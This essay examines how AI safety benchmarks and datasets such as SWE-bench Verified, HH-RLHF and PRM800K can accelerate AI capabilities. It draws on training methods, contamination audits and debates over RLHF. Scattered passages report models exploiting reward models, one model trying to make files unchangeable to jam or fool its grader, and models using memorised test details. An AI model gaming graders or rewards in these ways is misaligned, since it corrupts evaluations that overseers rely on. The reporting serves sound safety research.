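# When AI Safety Benchmarks, Datasets and Verification Tools Speed Up AI Capabilities

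## How a safety release can speed up AI development

AI safety researchers publish tests, datasets, simulated workplaces and proof tools to help people find out what AI models can do and limit the harm they cause. AI developers can use the same material to make their models more capable. Anyone who builds such a tool therefore has to decide whether publishing it will reduce the danger more than hasten it.

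SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic grading, is a good example. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that it wanted a more reliable way to track how far its models could act autonomously, one of the risk categories in its safety rules. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reported that scores on the test had become a standard part of launches of the most capable models. Researchers also use the test when they try to improve coding models. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed a better way to train such models and showed the improvement on two tests, one of which was SWE-bench Verified.

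### The tools

A benchmark compares AI models by scoring them on a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, software problems or office chores. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists what such tests should cover: knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy. The last two matter most for speeding up AI development. Few companies want to sell a model that is good at making nerve gas, but nearly all want one that can do research and work for hours without help. People with no interest in safety are therefore eager to use tests of those skills.

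An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and automatic grading, in which developers can test or train a model. For a programming task, it might be a sealed-off computer holding a codebase. The model repeatedly types commands and reads the output, then gets a grade at the end. A model that takes a series of actions like this is called an agent. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, formally describe an environment as a set of hidden states, the agent's available actions, rules for how each action changes the state, the observations the agent receives, and a reward. They include both evaluation and training among its purposes.

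The verifier is the program that decides whether an answer is correct. SWE-bench Verified uses two groups of software tests for this. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there shows that the model broke something else. The model doesn't see either group while it works.

Software tests check only particular cases. Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program or design meets a written specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Systems such as Lean include a proof checker, a program that inspects every step of the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the program meets the specification on every input the specification covers. The specification can still be wrong. For example, an engineer might require a sorting program's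 output to be in ascending order but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the proof checker will accept the proof. A proof checker is also a verifier, so developers can train models against it.

### From automatic grading to training

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, named the method that links testing and training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" ("from" is also commonly used in place of "with"). The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a reported bug in a codebase. The model makes several attempts, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The verifier checks each attempt and returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero if it isn't. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers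 to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely and what it did in the failed ones less likely. The developer repeats this with many tasks.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores the attempts at a task against each other. As Li and colleagues set it out, each attempt gets an advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero). Say a model tries a task eight times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Positive numbers push the model towards that behaviour and negative numbers push it away. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that task.

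A benchmark with a grader is useful for training only if it has enough tasks that the model can solve some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training experiments, describes a run on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in which the model earned a reward only if the tests passed. The experimenters report that they failed, and they attribute half of the failure to the difficulty of the setup.

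Where the method works, it doesn't require worked solutions. The developer needs tasks, a safe place to attempt them, and a reliable grader, all of which a good benchmark contains. The grader is often the weak point. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that most software engineering training tasks come from automated pipelines whose tests haven't been checked for quality, so the rewards may be wrong. A safety team that spends months checking its graders to get an accurate measurement has also fixed one of the main problems in training models.

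### The ways a release speeds progress

The simplest way is for developers to train a model directly on the problems, reference solutions or human ratings in a release. They can also do this by accident, because they collect training text from the public internet, where copies of the release end up. In 2026, OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original bug fix or the exact wording of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some publishers put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find the data and leave it out, but this works only if developers look for the marker.

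A release can also serve as a reward signal. The method for building the tasks may matter more than the tasks themselves, because the few hundred problems that are enough for a measurement are far too few for most training. Once people have seen how to turn an old bug report and its tests into a graded task, they can automate the process. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces this progression in software from small, hand-picked test sets to SWE-Gym, which turned real bug reports into training environments, then to SWE-smith, which plants artificial bugs in real code and yields tens of thousands of tasks, and then to SWE-Universe, which has around a million.

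A public leaderboard can speed up development even if nobody trains on the release, because developers keep the design choices that raise their scores. Much of this work happens outside the big companies. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of SWE-bench problems, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, the software that wraps around a model and lets it use tools. People outside OpenAI had found better ways to use the same model, and the public leaderboard gave them a place to show their results.

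A safety release can also help developers diagnose their models' weaknesses. Running a broad test gives them a list of failures, which is a fair guide to what to work on next. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed tests can affect research priorities, which suggests that test results help set those priorities.

Finally, a striking result can draw money and people into the field. An investor who sees agents go from failing most office tasks to passing half may invest more in them, and a graduate student may switch topics. This effect is the hardest to trace because the investor has usually seen many other things too.

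Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret prevents only some of these effects. If a lab keeps the tasks as a held-out set, developers can't train on them, either as data or for reward. But if the lab publishes the scores, developers can still compete on them and investors can still get excited about them. If it also gives each developer a breakdown of its model's failures, the developer can still use the benchmark to diagnose weaknesses. A release can therefore have a large capabilities externality, the term researchers use for the side effect of safety work on AI ability, even if developers never see the questions.

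### Score, ability and timing

Showing that developers used a release does not show that the release sped up AI. People often argue as though it does, which leaves two gaps in their argument.

The first distinction is between a higher score and a real gain in ability. A model that has seen the answers will score higher without being any better at the job. By 2026, OpenAI wrote, improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the test in training. Models can also try to manipulate the grader. The logs in *What Broke & Why* show a model trying to make files unchangeable, which can jam the environment or fool the grader. Finding a real gain requires tasks that the developer neither trained on nor tuned for. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a blog post on this kind of training, recommends tracking two scores from the start, one on tasks like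 those in training and one on a separate test written by people. If only the first rises, the model has improved only on tasks like those it trained on. Contamination doesn't rule out a real gain, though. A model may have memorised some answers and also become a better programmer, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

The other gap is between a real gain and counterfactual acceleration. If a capability arrives at time T₁ with a release and would have arrived at T₀ without it, the release accelerated it by T₀ − T₁. A lab might train on a free bookkeeping environment in March and get a model that really is better at bookkeeping. If the lab's own engineers would have finished a similar environment in May, and nothing else would have held the work up, the release brought the capability forward by two months. If a contractor was already selling one in March,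 the release saved the lab some money but hardly any time. For a smaller company that could afford neither engineers nor a contractor, the same release might bring the capability forward by a year, which narrows the leader's head start without advancing the frontier.

T₀ can't be observed, so every figure for counterfactual acceleration is an estimate, and the same facts can support different estimates. SWE-bench's problems came from public code repositories that any developer could have mined, which suggests a small acceleration. But later collections that look like substitutes may have copied the benchmark's format. If they did, they are part of its effect and shouldn't count as evidence that it made no difference. Adding up the effects of many releases is also unreliable, because two environments that teach the same skill may each look dispensable because the other one exists.

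### The case for releasing

Most people who publish these tools know that a release can speed up AI development, and they publish anyway for good reasons. The evaluation group METR exists so that dangerous AI does not take the world by surprise, according to its founder Beth Barnes in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). To provide that warning, tests for a dangerous capability must exist before the capability does.

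Governments and companies also need a common measure. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments. Under many plans of this sort, a company takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, observes that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that highly consequential decisions about releasing models already rest partly on these evaluations. If every company wrote its own evaluations in private, outsiders could not compare the results or judge whether the threshold was sensible.

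Outsiders also catch mistakes. The original SWE-bench, a public test, contained tasks that were close to impossible, so OpenAI's staff made SWE-bench Verified. They credit Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the problems. Those faults made models look less capable than they were, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made the most direct argument that these benefits outweigh the acceleration. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he says that sharing tasks, evaluation methods and results significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even though it may bring more investment into the field. He would also share small improvements in agent design where they are hard to separate from the results. His argument depends on companies and governments acting on the information. If they learn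 that a model is dangerous and carry on as before, the release will have sped up AI development and done little for safety. Publishing a test also makes contamination more likely, which makes its warnings less reliable, so the benefit of a release may fade while any acceleration it caused remains.

*The Singapore Consensus* treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, where rivals gain from working together, but says that methods for drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

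### Differential development

Much of this debate goes back to an idea in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since a ban would fail somewhere. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. They should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines should be developed before engineered diseases. Bostrom called this policy "differential technological development", and it is also known as "differential development".

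Bostrom also writes that developments which help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, except when a responsible country makes them and gains a lead. By that standard, a released tool improves security only if it helps safety researchers more than it helps everyone else. Deciding which technologies to speed up can be hard. Bostrom listed superintelligence itself among the technologies worth having early, arguing that it could help with the other dangers.

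*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research funders, regulators and companies. It recommends delaying or halting technologies that raise a risk and advancing three kinds that lower it. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each kind in a chapter of the same title. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does to a power plant, or help monitor it. Defensive technologies, like seat belts, protect people from it. Substitutes do the same job with less danger, like solar power in place of coal. A dangerous-capability evaluation fits best as a safety technology used for monitoring. Formal verification could count as a safety technology when engineers apply it to an AI system and as a defensive one when they use it to protect other software from attack.

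Sandbrink and colleagues attach two conditions: someone must be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They find that both sometimes hold. Sandberg is more doubtful about general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. A benchmark of how well a model works on its own measures a general-purpose ability.

Sandberg also describes a problem with actions that have global effects even if only one person takes them, such as making a secret public. Publishing a training environment is much the same. Suppose ten labs each hold a tool that would do net harm if released, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same arithmetic helps when a tool does more good than harm, since nine funders can wrongly turn it down and it will still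 exist if the tenth pays.

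## Two alignment datasets: HH-RLHF and PRM800K

Anthropic's HH-RLHF and OpenAI's PRM800K were released in 2022 and 2023, long enough ago that most of their effects have already shown up. HH-RLHF contains people's choices between chatbot answers, and PRM800K contains people's judgments of individual steps in maths solutions. Each company published its dataset to help alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, and also reported that the method behind its data made models more capable.

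### HH-RLHF

Developers who want to reward a model for good advice, for example about a job interview, need human judgement because no program can check whether the advice is good. But people are too slow to read every answer a model produces in training, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second model to predict which answers people would prefer.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two answers at every turn, and the chat continued from the answer they picked. In helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful and honest answer. In "red-team" conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the *more* harmful one.

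The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a conversation and gives the latest answer a score. Training pushes the score of the better answer above the score of the worse one. If the two scores differ by Δ, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A score gap of 1 between two answers means about a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot, using the score as the reward. The reward model can grade any number of new answers without anyone reading them.

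The score is only an estimate of what people would choose, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the errors in it. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both reward models gave the chatbot similar scores. After that, the reward model used to train the chatbot gave it higher scores than the other reward model did.

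They collected about 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 from red-teaming. Nearly three quarters of this alignment dataset was about making a chatbot more useful, and Anthropic published that part first. The labels were rough. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

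Bai and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to check and build on safety results, which is hard if every company keeps its data private. They accepted that language models can do harm, but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". Their own paper gives reasons to doubt this, since anyone who can train a model to be harmless can flip the sign of the reward and train it to be harmful. A bug had already done this to a version of GPT-2.

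The paper also reports an "alignment bonus". After RLHF, Anthropic's larger models did better on general language tests when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some. Smaller models did worse. RLHF on ordinary conversation also raised the programming scores of models that specialised in code. The researchers thought this was probably because the models had become better at following instructions. Users can get more work out of a model that follows instructions better, even if it has learned nothing new.

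Anthropic's documentation did address misuse. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) includes a datasheet describing a related release of full red-team conversations and their proper uses. It warns that people could use the conversations to train more harmful models and should not do so. It also notes that the conversations don't cover every kind of attack. Bai and colleagues add that the red-team comparisons are probably poor for teaching good behaviour, because the workers steered each conversation towards the worse answer. These warnings don't address speeding up AI capabilities.

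Developers outside Anthropic used the data. A library catalogue entry by Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), *Anthropic Helpfulness and Harmlessness (HH) dataset*, describes it as commonly used for training chatbots. Google Dataset Search lists versions that other people repackaged in 2023, including one by Alex Havrilla, apparently for training reward models, and one by a team at Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. In safety research, *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) used the 38,961 red-team conversations to study different kinds of threat. These sources show that people used the data, but not how much it improved developers' chatbots or how long developers would have waited without it.

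### PRM800K

Maths answers are easy to check automatically, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to judge maths solutions. Outcome supervision gives each solution one label, usually from an automatic check of the final answer, while process supervision labels each step.

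One of the problems asks for the average mark in a class of 30, where 20 students scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The marks total 2,520, so the average is 84. In one attempt, GPT-4 set up the sum correctly but made a mistake simplifying it, changing 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 to 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100. This gave a total of 2,500 and an answer of 83.33. A reward model trained with outcome supervision would learn only that the solution is wrong, while one trained with process supervision would learn that the first six steps are fine and the seventh is not.

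Suppose another attempt works out 20 × 80 as 1,500 and 8 × 90 as 820. The mistakes cancel, so the total is still 2,520 and the answer is still 84. An automatic check of the final answer would accept this solution and so train the reward model to score bad arithmetic as good. A person checking each step would reject it at the first multiplication.

OpenAI asked people to mark each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers usually stopped at the first bad step. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had the wrong final answer but that their best reward model at the time had rated highly, because it could learn the most from these. A smaller experiment suggested that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a public collection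 of competition maths problems.

For the main test, the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The reward model picked one solution per problem, and an automatic check marked its final answer. The process-trained model scored a solution by estimating the probability that each step was correct and multiplying those probabilities. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 90%, but if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to about 9%. The solutions it picked were right 78.2% of the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%.

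That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as many, while the process-trained model's solutions had been chosen to be instructive. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model trained on the same solutions, labelled by the large process-trained model instead of humans. Process supervision again did better. It also did better on recent science and maths exams that GPT-4 couldn't have seen, scoring 72.9% against 63.8%. An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference on primary-school maths, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to its having fewer step labels.

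### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer. Lightman and colleagues argue that a high tax discourages companies from using safer methods, because they are under pressure to deploy the most capable model. They regard process supervision as safer because it rewards reasoning that people can read and have approved, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to exploit the reward. Process supervision also scored higher, so they say it has a *negative* alignment tax and hope this will lead companies to adopt it. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), adds the qualification "at least in the math domain".

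A negative alignment tax is a capabilities externality that the researchers welcome. In this argument, developers adopt the safer method because it makes models more capable, so nobody can get the safety benefit without also speeding up capabilities.

The experiment was also a weak test of the safety half of the claim. GPT-4 stayed the same throughout, and the reward model only chose among solutions GPT-4 had already written. The paper states that it did not try to improve GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, so it didn't test whether a model trained against step-by-step rewards would reason more honestly or learn to write steps that merely look good.

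### What happened to process rewards

Other researchers soon replaced human step labels, which *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls prohibitively expensive. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces the line of work from Lightman and colleagues to Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, which generated step labels automatically. The basic method is to stop a solution after some step and have a model finish it many times. If seven of eight continuations starting just before a step reach the right answer, but only one of eight starting just after it does, that step is probably bad. This requires only problems with known final answers.

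Process reward models have also spread beyond maths. *BioPRM* (2026) applies the idea to laboratory protocols in biology and mentions earlier versions for science and medicine. Safety researchers use PRM800K too. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) presents a dataset for research on how people can supervise AI. It calls PRM800K a rich resource, but asks whether its success will carry over to fields such as law and medicine, where mistakes are less clear-cut.

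The results have been mixed. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models usually did badly on problems harder than those in MATH, and worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues describe process reward scores as often noisy, though they still use them in training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against these scores can learn to exploit their errors.

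DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already encountered this problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained an open reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, with simple rules to check the final answer and the format. It avoided learned reward models of either kind for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek had tried process rewards early in the project but, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it also dropped them because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

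Training with outcome rewards raised the score of R1-Zero, the first version of the model, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult school maths competition. Both scores come from the same starting model, so leaked questions alone are a poor explanation for the rise.

DeepSeek's experience is consistent with the 2023 result, since process supervision may be better for picking a solution and still be worse for training a model. During reinforcement learning, a model can adapt to the reward model's weaknesses over thousands of rounds, which it can't do when the reward model only chooses among finished solutions.

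### The 500 problems

The test set from PRM800K has stayed in use longer than the labels. MATH came with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues wanted more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into PRM800K, kept 500, chosen at random, for testing, and published the list. Anyone who trained on PRM800K then needed to test on those 500, because the other 4,500 had become training data.

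Developers call this set MATH-500, and it became a standard benchmark for reasoning models. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 97.3% with single attempts. Less than two years earlier, GPT-4 had needed 1,860 attempts per problem and a reward model to reach 78.2%. R1's score leaves only about 14 problems unsolved, too few to separate strong models. Some of the rise may be due to contamination. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues already thought it likely that some MATH test problems were in their models' training text, since people discuss them online.

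For DeepSeek-R1, the step labels seem to have been the least important part of the PRM800K release. DeepSeek argues that reasoning models need hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. MATH had supplied questions with checkable answers since 2021. PRM800K added a shared score to aim for and showed publicly how much ability GPT-4 had beyond what its typical answers revealed. On one trigonometry problem, GPT-4 succeeded once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model still found a correct solution. That would have encouraged anyone looking for ways to bring out such ability, though there is no way to tell how many labs needed the encouragement. OpenAI gained nothing from publishing labels it already had.

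### Did human-feedback research speed up AI?

People have argued much more about RLHF itself than about either dataset. Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, which later used it to train ChatGPT. Two months after launch, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended his decision to work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

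Christiano argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until they have the basic solutions working. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, use the same techniques. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought RLHF had mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway as it came to matter more. He also thought that holding it back would hide how capable models already were and lead to a more abrupt jump later.

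The replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* were mostly about ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. He also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was a convenient chatbot that anyone could try, and because the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect.

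The disagreement depends on how good a product OpenAI could have made without RLHF, and the evidence on that is poor. OpenAI had released one model with supervised training and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. Another commenter noted that the two might also have had different underlying data. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But it was a guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and Sydney also repeated itself in ways that older supervised models did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Christiano's comparison may also understate the value of RLHF, because a company launching a public chatbot worries more about rare, embarrassing answers than about average quality, and RLHF may help most with those.

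Habryka, the critic, and Christiano, the defender, were closer on the size of the effect than they had sounded, and both guessed at a delay of weeks rather than years. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building advanced AI and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks.

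Another commenter argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner makes a difference even if it is bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but developing RLHF sooner could also do harm even if it was bound to happen. For his defence to succeed, safety researchers must have learned useful things from RLHF years before it was commercially valuable, and companies must have adopted it at about the same time as they would have without that work. ChatGPT appeared less than two years after Christiano left OpenAI, so it is hard to be sure about the timing.

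### Publishing a method and publishing data

Releasing HH-RLHF may not have sped up AI much, even if Habryka is right about RLHF. OpenAI had already used its own human comparisons to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Bai and colleagues discuss that work in the paper that introduced Anthropic's dataset. ChatGPT therefore didn't depend on Anthropic's release. A company that knows the method can also collect its own comparisons fairly easily. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's comparisons.

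Later developers could replace most of the human raters with AI models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used feedback from an AI model for harmlessness. To train R1 to be helpful in ordinary conversation, DeepSeek had its own model compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a reward model on these ranked pairs, much as Bai and colleagues had described, but without human rankings.

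Preference data also goes out of date. Reward models rank answers less accurately when all of them are good, so Anthropic retrained its reward models roughly every week on comparisons of answers from its newest chatbots. The published files contain answers from 2022, so they are of little use for training a reward model to choose between two good answers from a much stronger model. They were most useful in the first year or two, to people who knew the method but couldn't pay for labels. The release may have saved those people months, though it would have done little to advance the frontier.

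PRM800K would have cost an outsider far more to reproduce, so its labels were more likely to make a difference. But automatic labelling arrived within about a year, and DeepSeek later got better results without step labels. Data and method are also harder to separate for PRM800K, because OpenAI published its labelling instructions with the labels, and a team could copy the procedure without training on the labels.

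## SWE-bench Verified, from risk test to training target

OpenAI cut the MATH test set to 500 problems, and a year later it cut SWE-bench to the same size, this time to measure a risk. Developers adopted the new subset, SWE-bench Verified, even more widely than the MATH one.

### From bug report to exam question

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew realistic programming problems from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source software. GitHub users report faults as "issues", and programmers offer fixes as "pull requests". Once a project accepts a fix, its public history already contains everything needed for a test problem: the complaint, the code before the fix, the fix itself, and often new tests that the programmer wrote to show that the fix works.

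The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix and threw out any task in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, or about one for every 40 pull requests collected.

The model receives the issue text, which averages about 195 words, and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. It must write a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The original fixes change about 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files, so finding where to make the change is a large part of the job. The grader applies the patch and runs the hidden tests, including a median of 51 that check whether the patch broke anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

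Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Nobody had to write questions or mark answers by hand, and Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that the procedure would work on any Python repository. This makes it easy to extend the test and to produce training data.

### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, treated a model's ability to finish software tasks alone as a key part of "Medium" risk from model autonomy. SWE-bench was an obvious way to measure this ability, but OpenAI found that many of the benchmark's tasks were unfair.

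One task was to fix a bug that made scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignore a user setting. The hidden test required the fixed code to show a warning with an exact wording. The issue describing the bug didn't mention a warning, and the project's developers had settled on the wording in a discussion the model couldn't see, so a model could fix the bug and still fail the test.

OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task independently. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a good solution, and they estimated how long the fix would take. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall. It admitted that this was probably too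 strict. From the roughly 540 tasks left, it kept 500, including as many of the long ones as possible. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. The new set's larger share of easy tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the increase.

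OpenAI published all the reviewers' ratings along with the 500 tasks. It also worked with the SWE-bench team to release new software that runs each task in a container, a package with the operating system and libraries the task needs. OpenAI warned at the time that training data taken from the internet probably included some of the tasks.

### A score for product launches

In late 2024, Anthropic wrote that SWE-bench Verified was popular partly because no model had yet passed 50%. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 62.3% in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November 2025.

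By then Anthropic was using the test in its marketing. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* says the model can match the best SWE-bench Verified score of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 while writing 76% fewer tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. The system card, the technical report published with the model, compares its score with 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 77.9% for OpenAI's best coding model. Opus 4.5 led OpenAI's model by 15 tasks out of 500. The system card also describes tests of agentic coding as evidence for the autonomy evaluations that Anthropic's safety policy requires, so Anthropic was using the same kind of score for both safety evaluation and marketing.

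Developers also raised scores without changing the model. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 23.2% with one scaffold and 38.8% with another. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and limits on attempt length in February 2026. Some of this is real progress, because a customer with the better scaffold gets more bugs fixed. But a chart that compares this year's model and scaffold with last year's makes the scaffold's improvement look like the model's.

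### The 2026 audit

Progress slowed in late 2025. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. When an engineer reported a flaw, another team checked it. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems were so flawed that even the best model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

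In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentioned, so any solution that used another name crashed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. A pull request for SymPy, a maths library, had fixed three faults, but the task described only one of them. Models fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

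OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500, which is still more than the 5–10% Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that solved every fair problem but couldn't guess the hidden requirements in the others would score about 84%.

Some models did seem to have information about the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests used a new option, edit_only, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled an edit_only option that was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noticed that the codebase was an unfinished version of Django 4.1, guessed that the hidden tests would check for the option, and added it. The model still had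 to write working code, but it used its memory of Django's later development to decide what to write.

OpenAI then looked for memorised tasks more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each task, and 15 turns to get details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. Given only the ID of another Django task, Gemini 3 Flash described the fault, which let usernames end in an invisible line break, and wrote out the correct fix with its line numbers. OpenAI gave examples rather than totals, so the probe shows that all three models had been trained on some of the material but doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

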